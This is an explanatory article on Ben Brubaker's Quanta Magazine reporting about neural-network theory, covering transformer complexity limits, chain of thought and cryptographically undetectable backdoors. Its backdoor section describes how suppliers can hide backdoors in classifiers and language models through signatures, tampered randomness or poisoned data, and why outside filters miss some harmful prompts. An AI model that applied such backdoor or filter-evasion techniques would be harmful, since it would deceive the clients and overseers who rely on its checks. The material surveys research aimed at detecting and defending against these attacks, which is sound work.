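# Ben Brubaker's Quanta Magazine reporting on the theory of neural networks

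## Who Ben Brubaker is and what he has written about neural networks

Ben Brubaker is a science journalist and former experimental physicist who covers theoretical computer science for *Quanta Magazine*, an online magazine about mathematics and basic science. Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of which problems step-by-step procedures can solve and how much time, memory or other resources they need. Since 2023 Brubaker has also written regularly about neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of these articles cover researchers' attempts to explain how the networks work and where they must fail.

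Brubaker graduated in physics from the University of Chicago in 2011, after first considering history or linguistics. He then spent a year at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, before doing a PhD at Yale on an experiment searching for a hypothetical particle that might make up dark matter. From 2017 to 2021 he was a postdoctoral researcher at JILA, a physics institute in Boulder, Colorado, where he studied the quantum behaviour of relatively large objects. He gives this account on the *About me* page of his personal website. His *Selected Stories*, on the same site, begins in February 2021 with freelance pieces for *The Conversation*, *Scientific American* and *Quanta*, nearly all about physics. He joined *Quanta*'s staff in October 2022.

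In *What I Learned Covering Computer Science in 2024*, Brubaker (2024) admits he knew "next to nothing" about computer science when he started covering it. His experience with code as a physicist had mainly been hunting for bugs in badly documented programs. His articles on neural networks report other people's theorems and experiments, and depend on the underlying papers for their authority.

### What a neural network is

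A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. With two inputs x₁ and x₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, it computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where f might replace negative numbers with zero. The network's behaviour depends on the weights, also called parameters, which set the strength of the connections between neurons. Connecting every neuron in a layer of 1,000 to every neuron in the next layer of 1,000 takes a million weights.

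Nobody writes these values in by hand. Researchers choose the size and layout of the network, set the parameters at random and let an algorithm adjust them. This adjustment is training. At each step the algorithm measures how far the network's output lies from the desired one, works out how that error would change if each parameter moved a little, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller:

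new value = old value − (step size × slope of the error)

The procedure is usually called stochastic gradient descent. "Gradient" refers to the slopes, and "stochastic" means that each step uses only a random sample of the data.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. During training, the model predicts the second word from the first, the third from the first two, and so on, and the training algorithm compares each prediction with the actual word. To write something new, the trained model produces one word, adds it to the text so far and repeats the process.

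Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a kind of network Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer contains components called attention heads, which scan the whole text and pick out the words that matter for predicting each next one. Ordinary layers of neurons then do most of the arithmetic, processing all the words at the same time on many processors. In Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* (2024), Brubaker credits this parallel design with the growth of networks from at most a few hundred million parameters to more than a trillion. The design speeds up only training. In ordinary use a transformer still produces one word at a time, and some researchers came to suspect that the parallel design had a drawback.

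### The articles

Neural networks are a minority subject in Brubaker's work. Most entries on Quanta Magazine's *Ben Brubaker* page, a running list of his articles, concern cryptography, quantum computing or algorithms. The pieces about neural networks themselves, with the question that each takes up, are these:

- 2 March 2023, *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*: can someone plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that a secret key sets off, that no test will find?
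- 5 October 2023, *Tiny Language Models Come of Age*: how small can a language model be and still write coherent English, if the English is simple enough?
- 21 March 2024, *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*: why do language models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps?
- 13 January 2025, *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn? Impossible Languages Point a Way*: do language models have more trouble learning invented languages whose rules occur in no human language?
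- 30 April 2025, *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*: what do researchers find when they record and alter a model's internal workings?
- 30 April 2025, *How Can AI ID a Cat? An Illustrated Guide*, made with the graphics editor Mark Belan: what is the basic mathematics by which a network learns to recognise an image?
- 24 September 2025, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, an interview with the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra: does explaining a model require the history of its training?
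- 7 January 2026, *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*: do models for images and models for text come to represent the world in the same way?
- 4 November 2026, *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts*: can a language model detect a "thought" that researchers have injected into its network?

The backdoor and chain-of-thought articles report theorems, while most of the others report experiments. A theorem covers every network that meets its assumptions, even if they are unrealistic, while an experiment covers only the networks tested. Brubaker returned to the question about invented languages in a newsletter, *AI Challenges Our Best Laws of Language* (2025), where he reported experiments in which the models had more difficulty with invented languages than with ordinary English. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that language models cannot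 tell such languages from ordinary ones.

Two further stories cover a different subject, using AI as a tool for mathematics and theory. In November 2022 Brubaker reported on mathematicians who built on a game-playing network's results to find new ways of multiplying matrices. In October 2026 he reported on three computer scientists who rushed to release a result of their own amid rumours of an AI proof of the Unique Games problem, one of the biggest problems in their field.

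Other *Quanta* writers have covered related topics, and their articles are easy to mistake for Brubaker's. *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (December 2025), about the filters that keep chatbots from giving out certain information, has much in common with his backdoor article, but Quanta Magazine's *Peter Hall* page lists it as Hall's. Brubaker's pages list nothing on grokking, in which a network that has only memorised its training examples suddenly begins, after much longer training, to get unfamiliar ones right. Anil Ananthaswamy wrote *Quanta*'s article on that, *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024). Quanta Magazine's *Anil Ananthaswamy* page also lists a January 2025 piece on the limits of chatbots that a reader could mistake for a sequel to Brubaker's chain-of-thought article.

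### How Brubaker explains the subject

*Quanta*'s writers take turns introducing its weekly newsletter, where Brubaker sometimes writes in the first person. Blogs have reposted several of these introductions. In the one most directly relevant to neural networks, *Why AI Systems Still Confound Researchers* (March 2024), Brubaker gives two reasons why the builders of a system can fail to understand it even when the underlying mathematics is fairly simple.

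Brubaker compares training a neural network to descending a mountain in small steps, each in the direction where the ground falls most steeply. The walker's position stands for the current values of all the parameters, and the altitude for the network's error. On a real mountain, a hiker using this method would soon end up in a crevasse, unaware of a much lower valley beyond the next ridge. But in the landscape of a large network, which has billions of dimensions, one for each parameter, the same method "works far better than it has any right to". Researchers lack a clear picture of that landscape, so they struggle to explain why training arrives at one set of parameters and not another.

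The second reason would remain even if somebody solved the first. Anyone who has a trained network's parameters can in principle follow every multiplication and addition from input to output. In a large network, though, the record of that arithmetic is enormous, and it is hard to work out from it what led to a particular answer. Brubaker made the point again in April 2025, in *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, and extended it to activations, the values that a network's internal components take while it processes a given input. Researchers can record all of these too, but "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation".

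Some researchers respond by looking for clues inside real systems, while others prove theorems about simpler ones. The March 2024 newsletter mostly covers the second group's results. Traditional statistical theory predicts that adding parameters beyond some point should make a model worse, yet larger networks almost always perform better. Researchers took a step towards resolving this conflict by proving that extra parameters can make a network's outputs less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. In another line of work, researchers established an exact mathematical correspondence between neural networks and older machine learning techniques that are easier to analyse, but it holds only for specific types of network. Brubaker acknowledges that theorems become harder to prove as the networks get closer to those people use, and that the huge, messy training data sets are hard to describe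 mathematically.

In the December 2024 newsletter, Brubaker places this work within computer science as a whole. He starts from a remark attributed to the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, that computer science is no more about computers than astronomy is about telescopes. He writes that the questions that interest him are simple without the notation, such as why some problems are harder than others or what randomness is. The last question he lists is how anyone can study algorithms whose inner workings nobody understands, and most of his articles on neural networks fall under it.

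He took up Dijkstra's remark again in Quanta Magazine's *Does Computer Science Need Computers?* (2026), an essay on how theorists can do without computing machines, although many of their questions would never have arisen without them. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow objected within days in *What is a Computer?* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. He calls the quotation apocryphal and the analogy wrong. In his view, computers are the stars of the subject, not its telescopes, if "computer" covers anything that turns inputs into outputs by some process, including a postal service or an auction. Much of the disagreement is about what "computer" means, since Brubaker uses it for machines. But Fortnow's wider sense suits the neural-network articles fairly well, because the theorists in the chain-of-thought story study the transformer itself as a computing device and ask which functions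 it can compute.

Most of the research articles have a similar structure. At or near the start, Brubaker introduces a familiar task, such as adding two long numbers on paper or deciding whether a bank should grant a loan. He then describes the simplified network that the researchers were able to analyse or had the resources to train, and explains the result with almost no formulas. Towards the end, outside researchers say what the work leaves out. The mountain passage follows much the same pattern in a few lines, moving from a familiar hike to the point where the comparison breaks down, but there Brubaker gives the caveat himself.

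This method makes his articles less precise. According to the central theorem in the chain-of-thought article, transformers that must answer at once cannot solve any problem outside "a specific complexity class", meaning a set of problems solvable within certain limits on time, memory or some other resource. Brubaker does not name the class. Readers learn roughly which problems probably lie beyond it, but have to go to the papers for the exact statement and its assumptions. In the backdoor article, however, he names the mathematical problem on which the strongest result depends.

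In March 2024, Brubaker discussed how he makes abstract topics accessible, and the difficulties of covering theory as a journalist, on a panel hosted by the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, California. When he mentioned the panel in the December newsletter, he added that the institute has a grant from the Simons Foundation, which also funds *Quanta*. The backdoor article has a connection to the foundation too, because the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, one of the four researchers behind the article's main result, directed the institute at the time. *Quanta* disclosed her role and the institute's foundation funding in an editor's note under the article, and stated that the foundation's funding decisions "have no influence on our coverage". The note alone cannot prove independence. The article also quotes outside researchers, including Aleksander Mądry of MIT, who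 was not surprised by the result and stressed how hard it would be to extend to larger networks.

Brubaker takes no position in these newsletters on the dangers of AI or on what governments should do about it. The broadest of them, *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with opposing claims that language models have mastered advanced reasoning or are mindless parrots, and that progress is speeding up or running into fundamental limits. Brubaker sides with none of them. He says people disagree partly because AI systems develop their internal mechanisms through trial and error, so observers "can't agree on what they're looking at", and he closes by calling the future of AI "profoundly uncertain". His choice of stories doesn't reveal a view either, since undetectable backdoors and the limits of transformers are both results in theoretical computer science, which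 *Quanta* hired him to cover. The warnings in the articles come from the people he interviews. For example, David Chiang, a machine learning researcher at the University of Notre Dame, says in the chain-of-thought article that people need to be very aware of what language models do badly.

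## Backdoors that cannot be detected, and the limits of AI filters

Training a large network takes expertise and computing power that many organisations lack, so they pay someone else to do it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked what a dishonest supplier could hide in such a network. Their example is a bank that orders a loan classifier, a network that sorts applications into "approve" and "deny". The bank can check the network's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the supplier could still sell approvals by planting a backdoor, which lets anyone with the secret key change the network's decision by slightly altering the application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

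Brubaker's March 2023 article in Quanta Magazine reports the team's conclusion that such a backdoor can be impossible to find. Researchers had already been planting and hunting for backdoors for years, mostly by trial and error, and they considered a backdoor well hidden if it got past the detectors of the day. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the four authors, compared this to cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people built systems that worked but had no theory to prove them secure.

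### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a network: the honest training procedure and the supplier's doctored one. Both use random numbers, so both can produce many different networks. A tester receives one network without knowing which procedure it came from, and has to guess. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no feasible tester does noticeably better than chance:

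|P(tester answers "backdoored" when it is) − P(tester answers "backdoored" when it isn't)| ≈ 0

"Feasible" means the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter comparable to the length of a key. "≈ 0" means the gap shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n.

A black-box tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, while a white-box tester also gets every weight in the network. Both definitions limit only how much the tester can compute, and a tester with unlimited time could try one possible key after another. Brubaker conveys this condition when he calls the backdoors' invisibility "as certain as the security of state-of-the-art encryption methods". Elsewhere he omits it, writing that no black-box test "could ever tell the difference".

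### Testing the model from outside

The black-box result relies on digital signatures. A digital signature is a string, attached to a message, that proves who sent it. The sender produces it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing many genuine ones. Cryptographers can build such a scheme from any one-way function, which is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The usual candidate is multiplying two large prime numbers. Computers can do this quickly, but recovering the primes from their product appears to take ordinary computers far too long. Most of modern cryptography depends on the unproven assumption that one-way functions exist.

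In the team's construction, the backdoored classifier gives the same answers as the original except on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester can notice a difference only by submitting such an input, and producing one without the secret key requires forging a signature. An efficient test that found the backdoor could therefore be used to forge signatures. The argument does not depend on how the original classifier works, so it holds for every classifier, provided one-way functions exist.

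Random testing is hopeless for a simpler reason. In a warm-up version of the construction, the chance that a given input triggers the backdoor by accident is 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of a secret string. For n = 128 that is about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. If the bank tries a trillion random applications, its chance of hitting the backdoor even once is at most

10¹² × 2⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁷

A trillion tests every second since the Big Bang would bring the chance to roughly 1 in 800 million. This calculation doesn't cover a tester who chooses inputs cleverly, so the proof needs the signatures for that case. The signatures also stop people from copying the trick, since even someone who has seen many doctored applications cannot produce a new one.

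The component that checks signatures sits beside the original network, so an inspector who reads the weights may well spot it, but could not set it off. Or Zamir, another of the authors, told Brubaker that advances in program obfuscation, a way of making code unintelligible, might one day hide the component in code that looks suspicious but doesn't prove there is a backdoor. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a trial of the signature method on image classification. The backdoor worked, but checking the signatures took a lot of computation.

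Brubaker's summary of the black-box result goes slightly too far, though this doesn't affect the theorem itself. He writes that "all cryptographic protocols rely on one-way functions", and concludes that undetectability is guaranteed as long as any kind of cryptography is possible. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, but some cryptography doesn't need them. For example, a message combined with a random key of the same length, used only once, stays secret no matter how much computing power an attacker has. Brubaker's own later articles on quantum cryptography, from June 2024 and July 2025, also qualify his claim by covering research on quantum protocols that might remain secure even if one-way functions did not exist.

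### Reading every weight

A client with its own experts might specify the network and the training procedure, supply the data, and examine every weight afterwards. To get past such a client, the team tampered only with the random numbers from which training starts.

The researchers proved that this works for random Fourier feature networks, which have a single layer of neurons between input and output. The weights into that layer are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the final weights. An honest supplier draws the random weights from a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. A dishonest supplier uses a distribution that looks the same in every direction except one, along which the values bunch into evenly spaced layers. Brubaker describes the honest distribution as a fuzzy ball and the doctored one as a stack of "Gaussian pancakes", the researchers'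 nickname for it. The direction of the layers is the secret key, and anyone who knows it can use this layering to flip the network's decisions.

Detecting this backdoor from the weights requires telling the two distributions apart, a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE). Earlier work had shown that CLWE is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. Newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers rely on the same kind of problems. Any efficient detector could therefore be used to solve those grid problems too.

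The team gave a second example, for another kind of network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption. Zamir cited it to Brubaker as evidence that the first was not "some magical alignment of stars". Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the second example's guarantee is somewhat weaker, because the tester's advantage tends to zero more slowly than the strict cryptographic definition requires.

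The article calls CLWE "a specific type of one-way function", which isn't quite right. Inverting a one-way function means finding an input that produces a given output, whereas solving CLWE only means deciding which of two distributions some samples came from. If CLWE is hard, one-way functions must exist, but nobody has shown the reverse. The white-box result therefore depends on a more specific assumption than the black-box one, which a reader of the article could easily miss.

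The white-box backdoor also gives its owner less than the article suggests. The 2022 paper acknowledged that anyone who sees a single doctored input beside the original can doctor others. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn's more damaging observation that someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger manipulations of the CLWE-based network than the key provides. The proof that nobody can detect the tampering still stands, but the supplier cannot sell exclusive power to manipulate the network.

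### Certifying that a model is robust

Small changes to an input can flip a classifier's decision even when nobody has planted a backdoor. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples, and a robust classifier is one that has none. Many groups have looked for ways to certify that a finished model is robust, but undetectable backdoors limit what such certificates can achieve.

Suppose that some training method always produces robust classifiers, and that a supplier can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. Then no efficient certifier can pass every robust classifier and fail all others. Each honestly trained classifier has a backdoored counterpart in which every input has an adversarial example nearby. The certifier would pass the first and fail the second, which would make the backdoor detectable.

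The argument applies to any training method when certifiers only query the model. When they read the weights, it applies only where the white-box proof does. It also covers only checks on the finished model. The client could instead supervise the training by supplying the random numbers and demanding a mathematical proof that the supplier used them as agreed. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. Supervision is also much harder to arrange when the client is paying for expertise, because the client then has no agreed procedure to check the supplier against.

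### Cleaning a model without finding anything

Zamir told Brubaker that the work does not mean people must avoid machine learning. A defender might remove a backdoor without detecting it, much as hand sanitiser works whether or not the hands are dirty.

Some obvious ways of doing this have weaknesses. The client could train the delivered network a little further, but the 2022 team proved that a supplier can rewrite any network, by adding one layer, so that it gives the same answers and further gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The client could also add random noise to each input several times and average the outputs, which cancels the effect of changes much smaller than the noise. But a supplier who knows the noise level can plan for larger changes, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

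Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a method with proofs for certain tasks, and credited the hygiene analogy to Zamir in Brubaker's article. They start from a technique of the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Take a program that adds numbers modulo some fixed number but goes wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results:

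(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y

All three additions are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error as small as desired, without having to find out where the program fails.

A backdoor is harder to deal with than random errors because the attacker chooses where its errors go. The defender therefore has to make each query on its own look like an ordinary random input. Suppose the correct output is close to a linear function of the input, such as a credit score that adds up weighted amounts. For a given applicant, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the applicant's data, runs the network on both, and extrapolates along the line. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. The queries will mostly miss the backdoor because the network is accurate on nearly all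 random inputs, which the defender can check beforehand.

The number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes more examples as the number of variables grows. However, the basic method loses precision, because small errors in the network's answers can grow in proportion to the number of variables. The paper contains similar results for polynomials and for some functions with yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

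All of this depends on knowing that the right answers follow a simple rule of a known kind. The same paper shows that when the answers have no structure, cleaning a model takes about as much data as training a new one. People mostly turn to neural networks when they know of no simple rule, so the proofs do not yet give the bank a practical defense. The authors call them preliminary evidence that the technique might work in practice.

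A defender could also leave the backdoor in place and try to detect when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game. The attacker picks a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger input, and changes the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger and almost nowhere else. The defender then sees a function and one input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The defender can do this efficiently for any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, detection takes no longer than running the tree once. But for general programs of moderate size, no efficient defence exists under certain cryptographic assumptions. Neural networks can compute such programs, so an efficient defence that works for all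 neural networks is unlikely.

### Deep networks and language models

Hardly anyone now uses the networks in the white-box proofs. In Brubaker's article, Mądry raised the difficulty that each layer of a deep network affects the next, and this "cascading behavior" gets in the way of proofs. Ordinary training also adjusts all the weights, so it might erase a pattern hidden in their starting values. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) note in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that the simple case also offers a clear standard for what a clean network looks like, because the weights come from a known random distribution. Nobody can write down such a distribution for a trained deep network.

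Attempts to get around this have had mixed success. Choudhary and colleagues offer a proof for image classifiers that have already been trained. Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored network with a clean network to which the supplier has added random noise, not with the original clean network. They also study modern image classifiers, but they conjecture, rather than prove, that the backdoors are undetectable.

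Bogdanov and colleagues proved a theorem for deep networks in July 2026. It is stronger than the 2022 result in one respect, because it holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. If the first layer turns n input numbers into m, the tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a million inputs and a hundred outputs, this bound is about 1 in 100.

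The conditions are demanding, however. Training must leave the random first layer untouched, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances, which is difficult for a classifier because it has to map many inputs to a few categories. The researchers tried their method on a network that turns pictures of clothes into lists of numbers. Its first layer reduces 784 values to 256, so the formula gives about 0.57, too large to guarantee much, and they leave the exact figure for future work. The backdoor also differs from the one in the bank example. Its key produces pairs of quite different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, whereas in the bank example a tiny change reverses a decision.

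The most general result for language models uses obfuscation, much as Zamir had imagined. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues showed how white-box undetectable backdoors could exist in a class of language models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the method is far from practical, and even the models without backdoors used for comparison have to contain obfuscated code.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by poisoning a language model's training data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this cannot give the same protection if the secret rule enters only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise them too. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for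 the model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. However, the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which may be hard to get, and the theorem does not cover an attacker who tampers with the weights or the randomness of training, as in the 2022 constructions.

### What a filter can miss

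Goldwasser also helped prove the theorem behind Peter Hall's *Quanta* article on chatbot filters. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that there are language models for which no outside filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. The proof assumes that some puzzles take a minimum amount of computing time to solve, whatever method one uses. The theorem establishes only that such models exist, and the researchers acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. Hall's headline, that AI protections "Will Always Have Holes", extends the claim to all models. The theorem does not cover filters as powerful as the model, and the paper's results on those filters concern models that cooperate with malicious users.

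## What a transformer can compute with and without written steps

Brubaker's March 2024 article in Quanta Magazine covers theorems about which problems a transformer can solve at all, and how that changes when it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In 2022, Google researchers had shown that prompting language models to produce such steps, called a chain of thought, let them solve problems that had seemed beyond them, but nobody had a good explanation for why it worked.

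Training is hard to analyse, so the theorists left it out. They asked whether a transformer could solve a given problem with some choice of parameter values. More training data won't help if no such values exist, and even if they do, training may fail to find them.

### Circuits and depth

The theorems compare transformers with Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit consists of gates, each of which takes in bits (zeros and ones) and outputs one bit. Wires carry the outputs to later gates and never loop back. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Depth corresponds to running time when gates work in parallel, because each gate waits only for the gates that feed into it.

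Brubaker's article refers to the complexity class TC⁰ without naming it. The class contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth is the same for every input length and whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. The gates can have any number of inputs and include threshold gates, which check whether at least k of their inputs are 1. One threshold gate can compute whether most of a million bits are 1s, while a circuit of two-input gates would need at least 20 layers just to take in all the bits.

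Another class, NC¹, allows only two-input gates but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length, so that doubling the input adds a fixed number of layers. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

### Answering at once

The earliest result in Brubaker's article comes from *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019). Pablo Barceló and two colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters can compute anything a Turing machine can, if it repeatedly takes its own output back in as input. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. However, the proof assumes that the transformer can calculate with infinitely precise numbers, which no real network can do. A single such number can store a text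 of any length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, replaced this assumption with a more realistic one. For an input of n words, every number inside their transformer has at most a constant multiple of log n bits. That is enough to number the positions in the text (11 bits for 2,048 words) but far too little to store the whole text in one place. They also required the transformer to produce its answer after one pass through its layers. They proved that everything such a transformer can compute lies in TC⁰.

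A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer mostly adds up values from many positions, which threshold circuits can do at fixed depth. A longer input makes the equivalent circuit wider but no deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They also say these limits might help learning by narrowing the range of functions a network can learn, though they have no evidence for this.

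Earlier limits of this kind allowed an unrelated circuit for each input length. Such collections of circuits can "solve" some problems that no algorithm can solve, which makes them hard to compare with real computers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one program with very little memory can generate all the circuits used in their result.

### A ball under five cups

Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups in a row, and someone rearranges the cups n times. Each rearrangement can send the cups anywhere. The first three might be:

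| Place before the move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place after move 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Place after move 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Place after move 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A ball that starts in place 2 goes to place 1, then to place 4, then back to place 1. A transformer that writes down each place ("1, 4, 1") needs only one look-up per step, no matter how many steps came before. It takes the last place it wrote, finds the next move and reads off the new place. After n steps, it has written the answer.

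A transformer that must answer in one pass could instead merge neighbouring moves. In the table, moves 1 and 2 together swap the cups in places 2 and 4, so one move can replace them. Merging in pairs turns 1,000 moves into 500, then 250, and leaves a single move after 10 rounds. A million moves take 20 rounds. The merges within a round can happen in parallel, but each round needs the results of the previous one, so the required depth grows with log n, which puts the problem in NC¹. The transformer's depth is fixed, so a deep network could handle quite long sequences this way but would eventually run out of layers.

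A cleverer method can avoid the rounds with up to four cups, because the problem breaks down into parts that need only counting. With two cups, for example, the ball has changed places if the number of swaps is odd. Five is the smallest number of cups for which no such breakdown exists. A method of fixed depth for five cups would imply that TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class.

The task in the papers is usually to find the final order of all five objects, not just the position of one. This requires the same depth, because five copies of a circuit that tracks the ball, one for each starting place, would give the complete order when run in parallel.

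The advantage of written steps in this example therefore rests on the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Recent progress in complexity theory has not settled it. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about circuits that add and multiply numbers, but Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he writes that a proof of the more famous conjecture P ≠ NP would have to show that every possible set of neural-network weights fails, along with every other efficient algorithm. A proof of TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ would have to rule out far fewer devices, but still infinitely many.

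Under a stricter assumption about precision, the limit in the cups example can be proved without a conjecture. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) assumed that every number has a fixed number of bits, however long the input, as in real hardware. They proved that one pass then stays within AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates but no threshold gates. Such circuits provably cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. The cups problem includes this task, because a one can stand for swapping the first two cups and a zero for leaving every cup in place.

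### How much the steps add

A team at Peking University applied the one-pass limit to school mathematics. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations. To keep every number a single symbol, they calculated modulo a prime. Modulo 7, for instance, a written solution might run:

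(2 + 3) × 4 − 6 → 5 × 4 − 6 → 6 − 6 → 0

If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no transformer of fixed depth can give the answers directly for all lengths, even if its width grows as a fixed power of the length. With written steps, five layers of fixed width are enough for the expressions and four for the equations, although the parameter values may depend on the maximum length. The obstacle to a direct answer is how much of the arithmetic has to happen in order, since the total amount is modest.

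Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the number of steps:

| Written steps | Scale for an input of length 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Only problems in L, the class solvable with memory for a few pointers into the input |
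| Linear | About 1,000 | All problems solvable by reading the input once with a fixed number of internal states, and some others |
| Polynomial | A million for n², a billion for n³ | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The cups problem belongs in the linear row, with five internal states, one for each place the ball can be. More generally, a suitable transformer can use t written steps to reproduce t steps of a Turing machine.

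A Turing machine can also simulate a transformer that uses t written steps on an input of length n, in time proportional to t² + n², ignoring logarithmic factors. So if a problem takes a Turing machine at least n³ steps, a transformer needs at least about n^1.5 written steps to solve it. For n = 1,000, that is about 32,000 steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Merrill told Brubaker that chain of thought "might not be the most economical way" around the limits of a single pass.

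Brubaker does not mention that the positive results depend on a slightly unusual transformer. Its attention heads spread their attention equally over the positions they select and cannot attend to the current position. The network can also rescale a chosen part of its internal values separately from the rest. The upper limits hold with or without these changes.

Brubaker also makes the result for short chains sound stronger than it is. According to his article, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that written steps bring little benefit until their number grows in proportion to the length of the input. They proved only that a logarithmic number of steps cannot take a transformer beyond L, a class that may be larger than TC⁰. They add that they know of no concrete problem where so few steps would help. Li and colleagues proved that a logarithmic number of steps adds nothing beyond AC⁰, but only for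 transformers with fixed precision.

Li and colleagues also explain most clearly why the steps matter. With T written steps, a transformer whose width grows only logarithmically can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. In effect, it writes down the gates' values in order, so each pass, though still shallow, can use the results of earlier ones.

The team then trained transformers on four tasks. The models could do modular addition, which is in TC⁰, without written steps, and needed only one layer to tell odd from even. The other three tasks, which were combining rearrangements, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, probably require work in sequence. The models could do these with a few layers if they wrote out steps, but otherwise they needed many layers or failed.

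### Why adding long numbers is a misleading example

Brubaker opens with the example of adding two 20-digit numbers, which people do column by column from the right. The theorems do not rule out a transformer adding them in a single pass, because all the carries can be found at once instead of one after another.

A carry enters a column if some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to at least 9. In 4,567 + 5,438, the ones column adds up to 15 and each of the other three adds up to 9, so the carry runs all the way to the left and the answer is 10,005. A circuit can check every pair of columns in parallel, using one AND gate with many inputs for each pair and one OR gate for each column to combine the results. Longer numbers need more gates but no more layers. Addition of two numbers is therefore in AC⁰, and hence in TC⁰. Li and colleagues note that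 modular addition is also in TC⁰ and so is easy to do in parallel.

This doesn't prove that a particular transformer can add long numbers in one pass, because a one-pass transformer might not be able to compute everything in TC⁰, even though everything it computes is in TC⁰. Still, the theorems don't explain why a language model gets a long sum wrong. The model may not have learned the method in training. Feng and colleagues' expressions are a better example of the limit, because nested brackets can force the calculation into an order that no known shortcut avoids.

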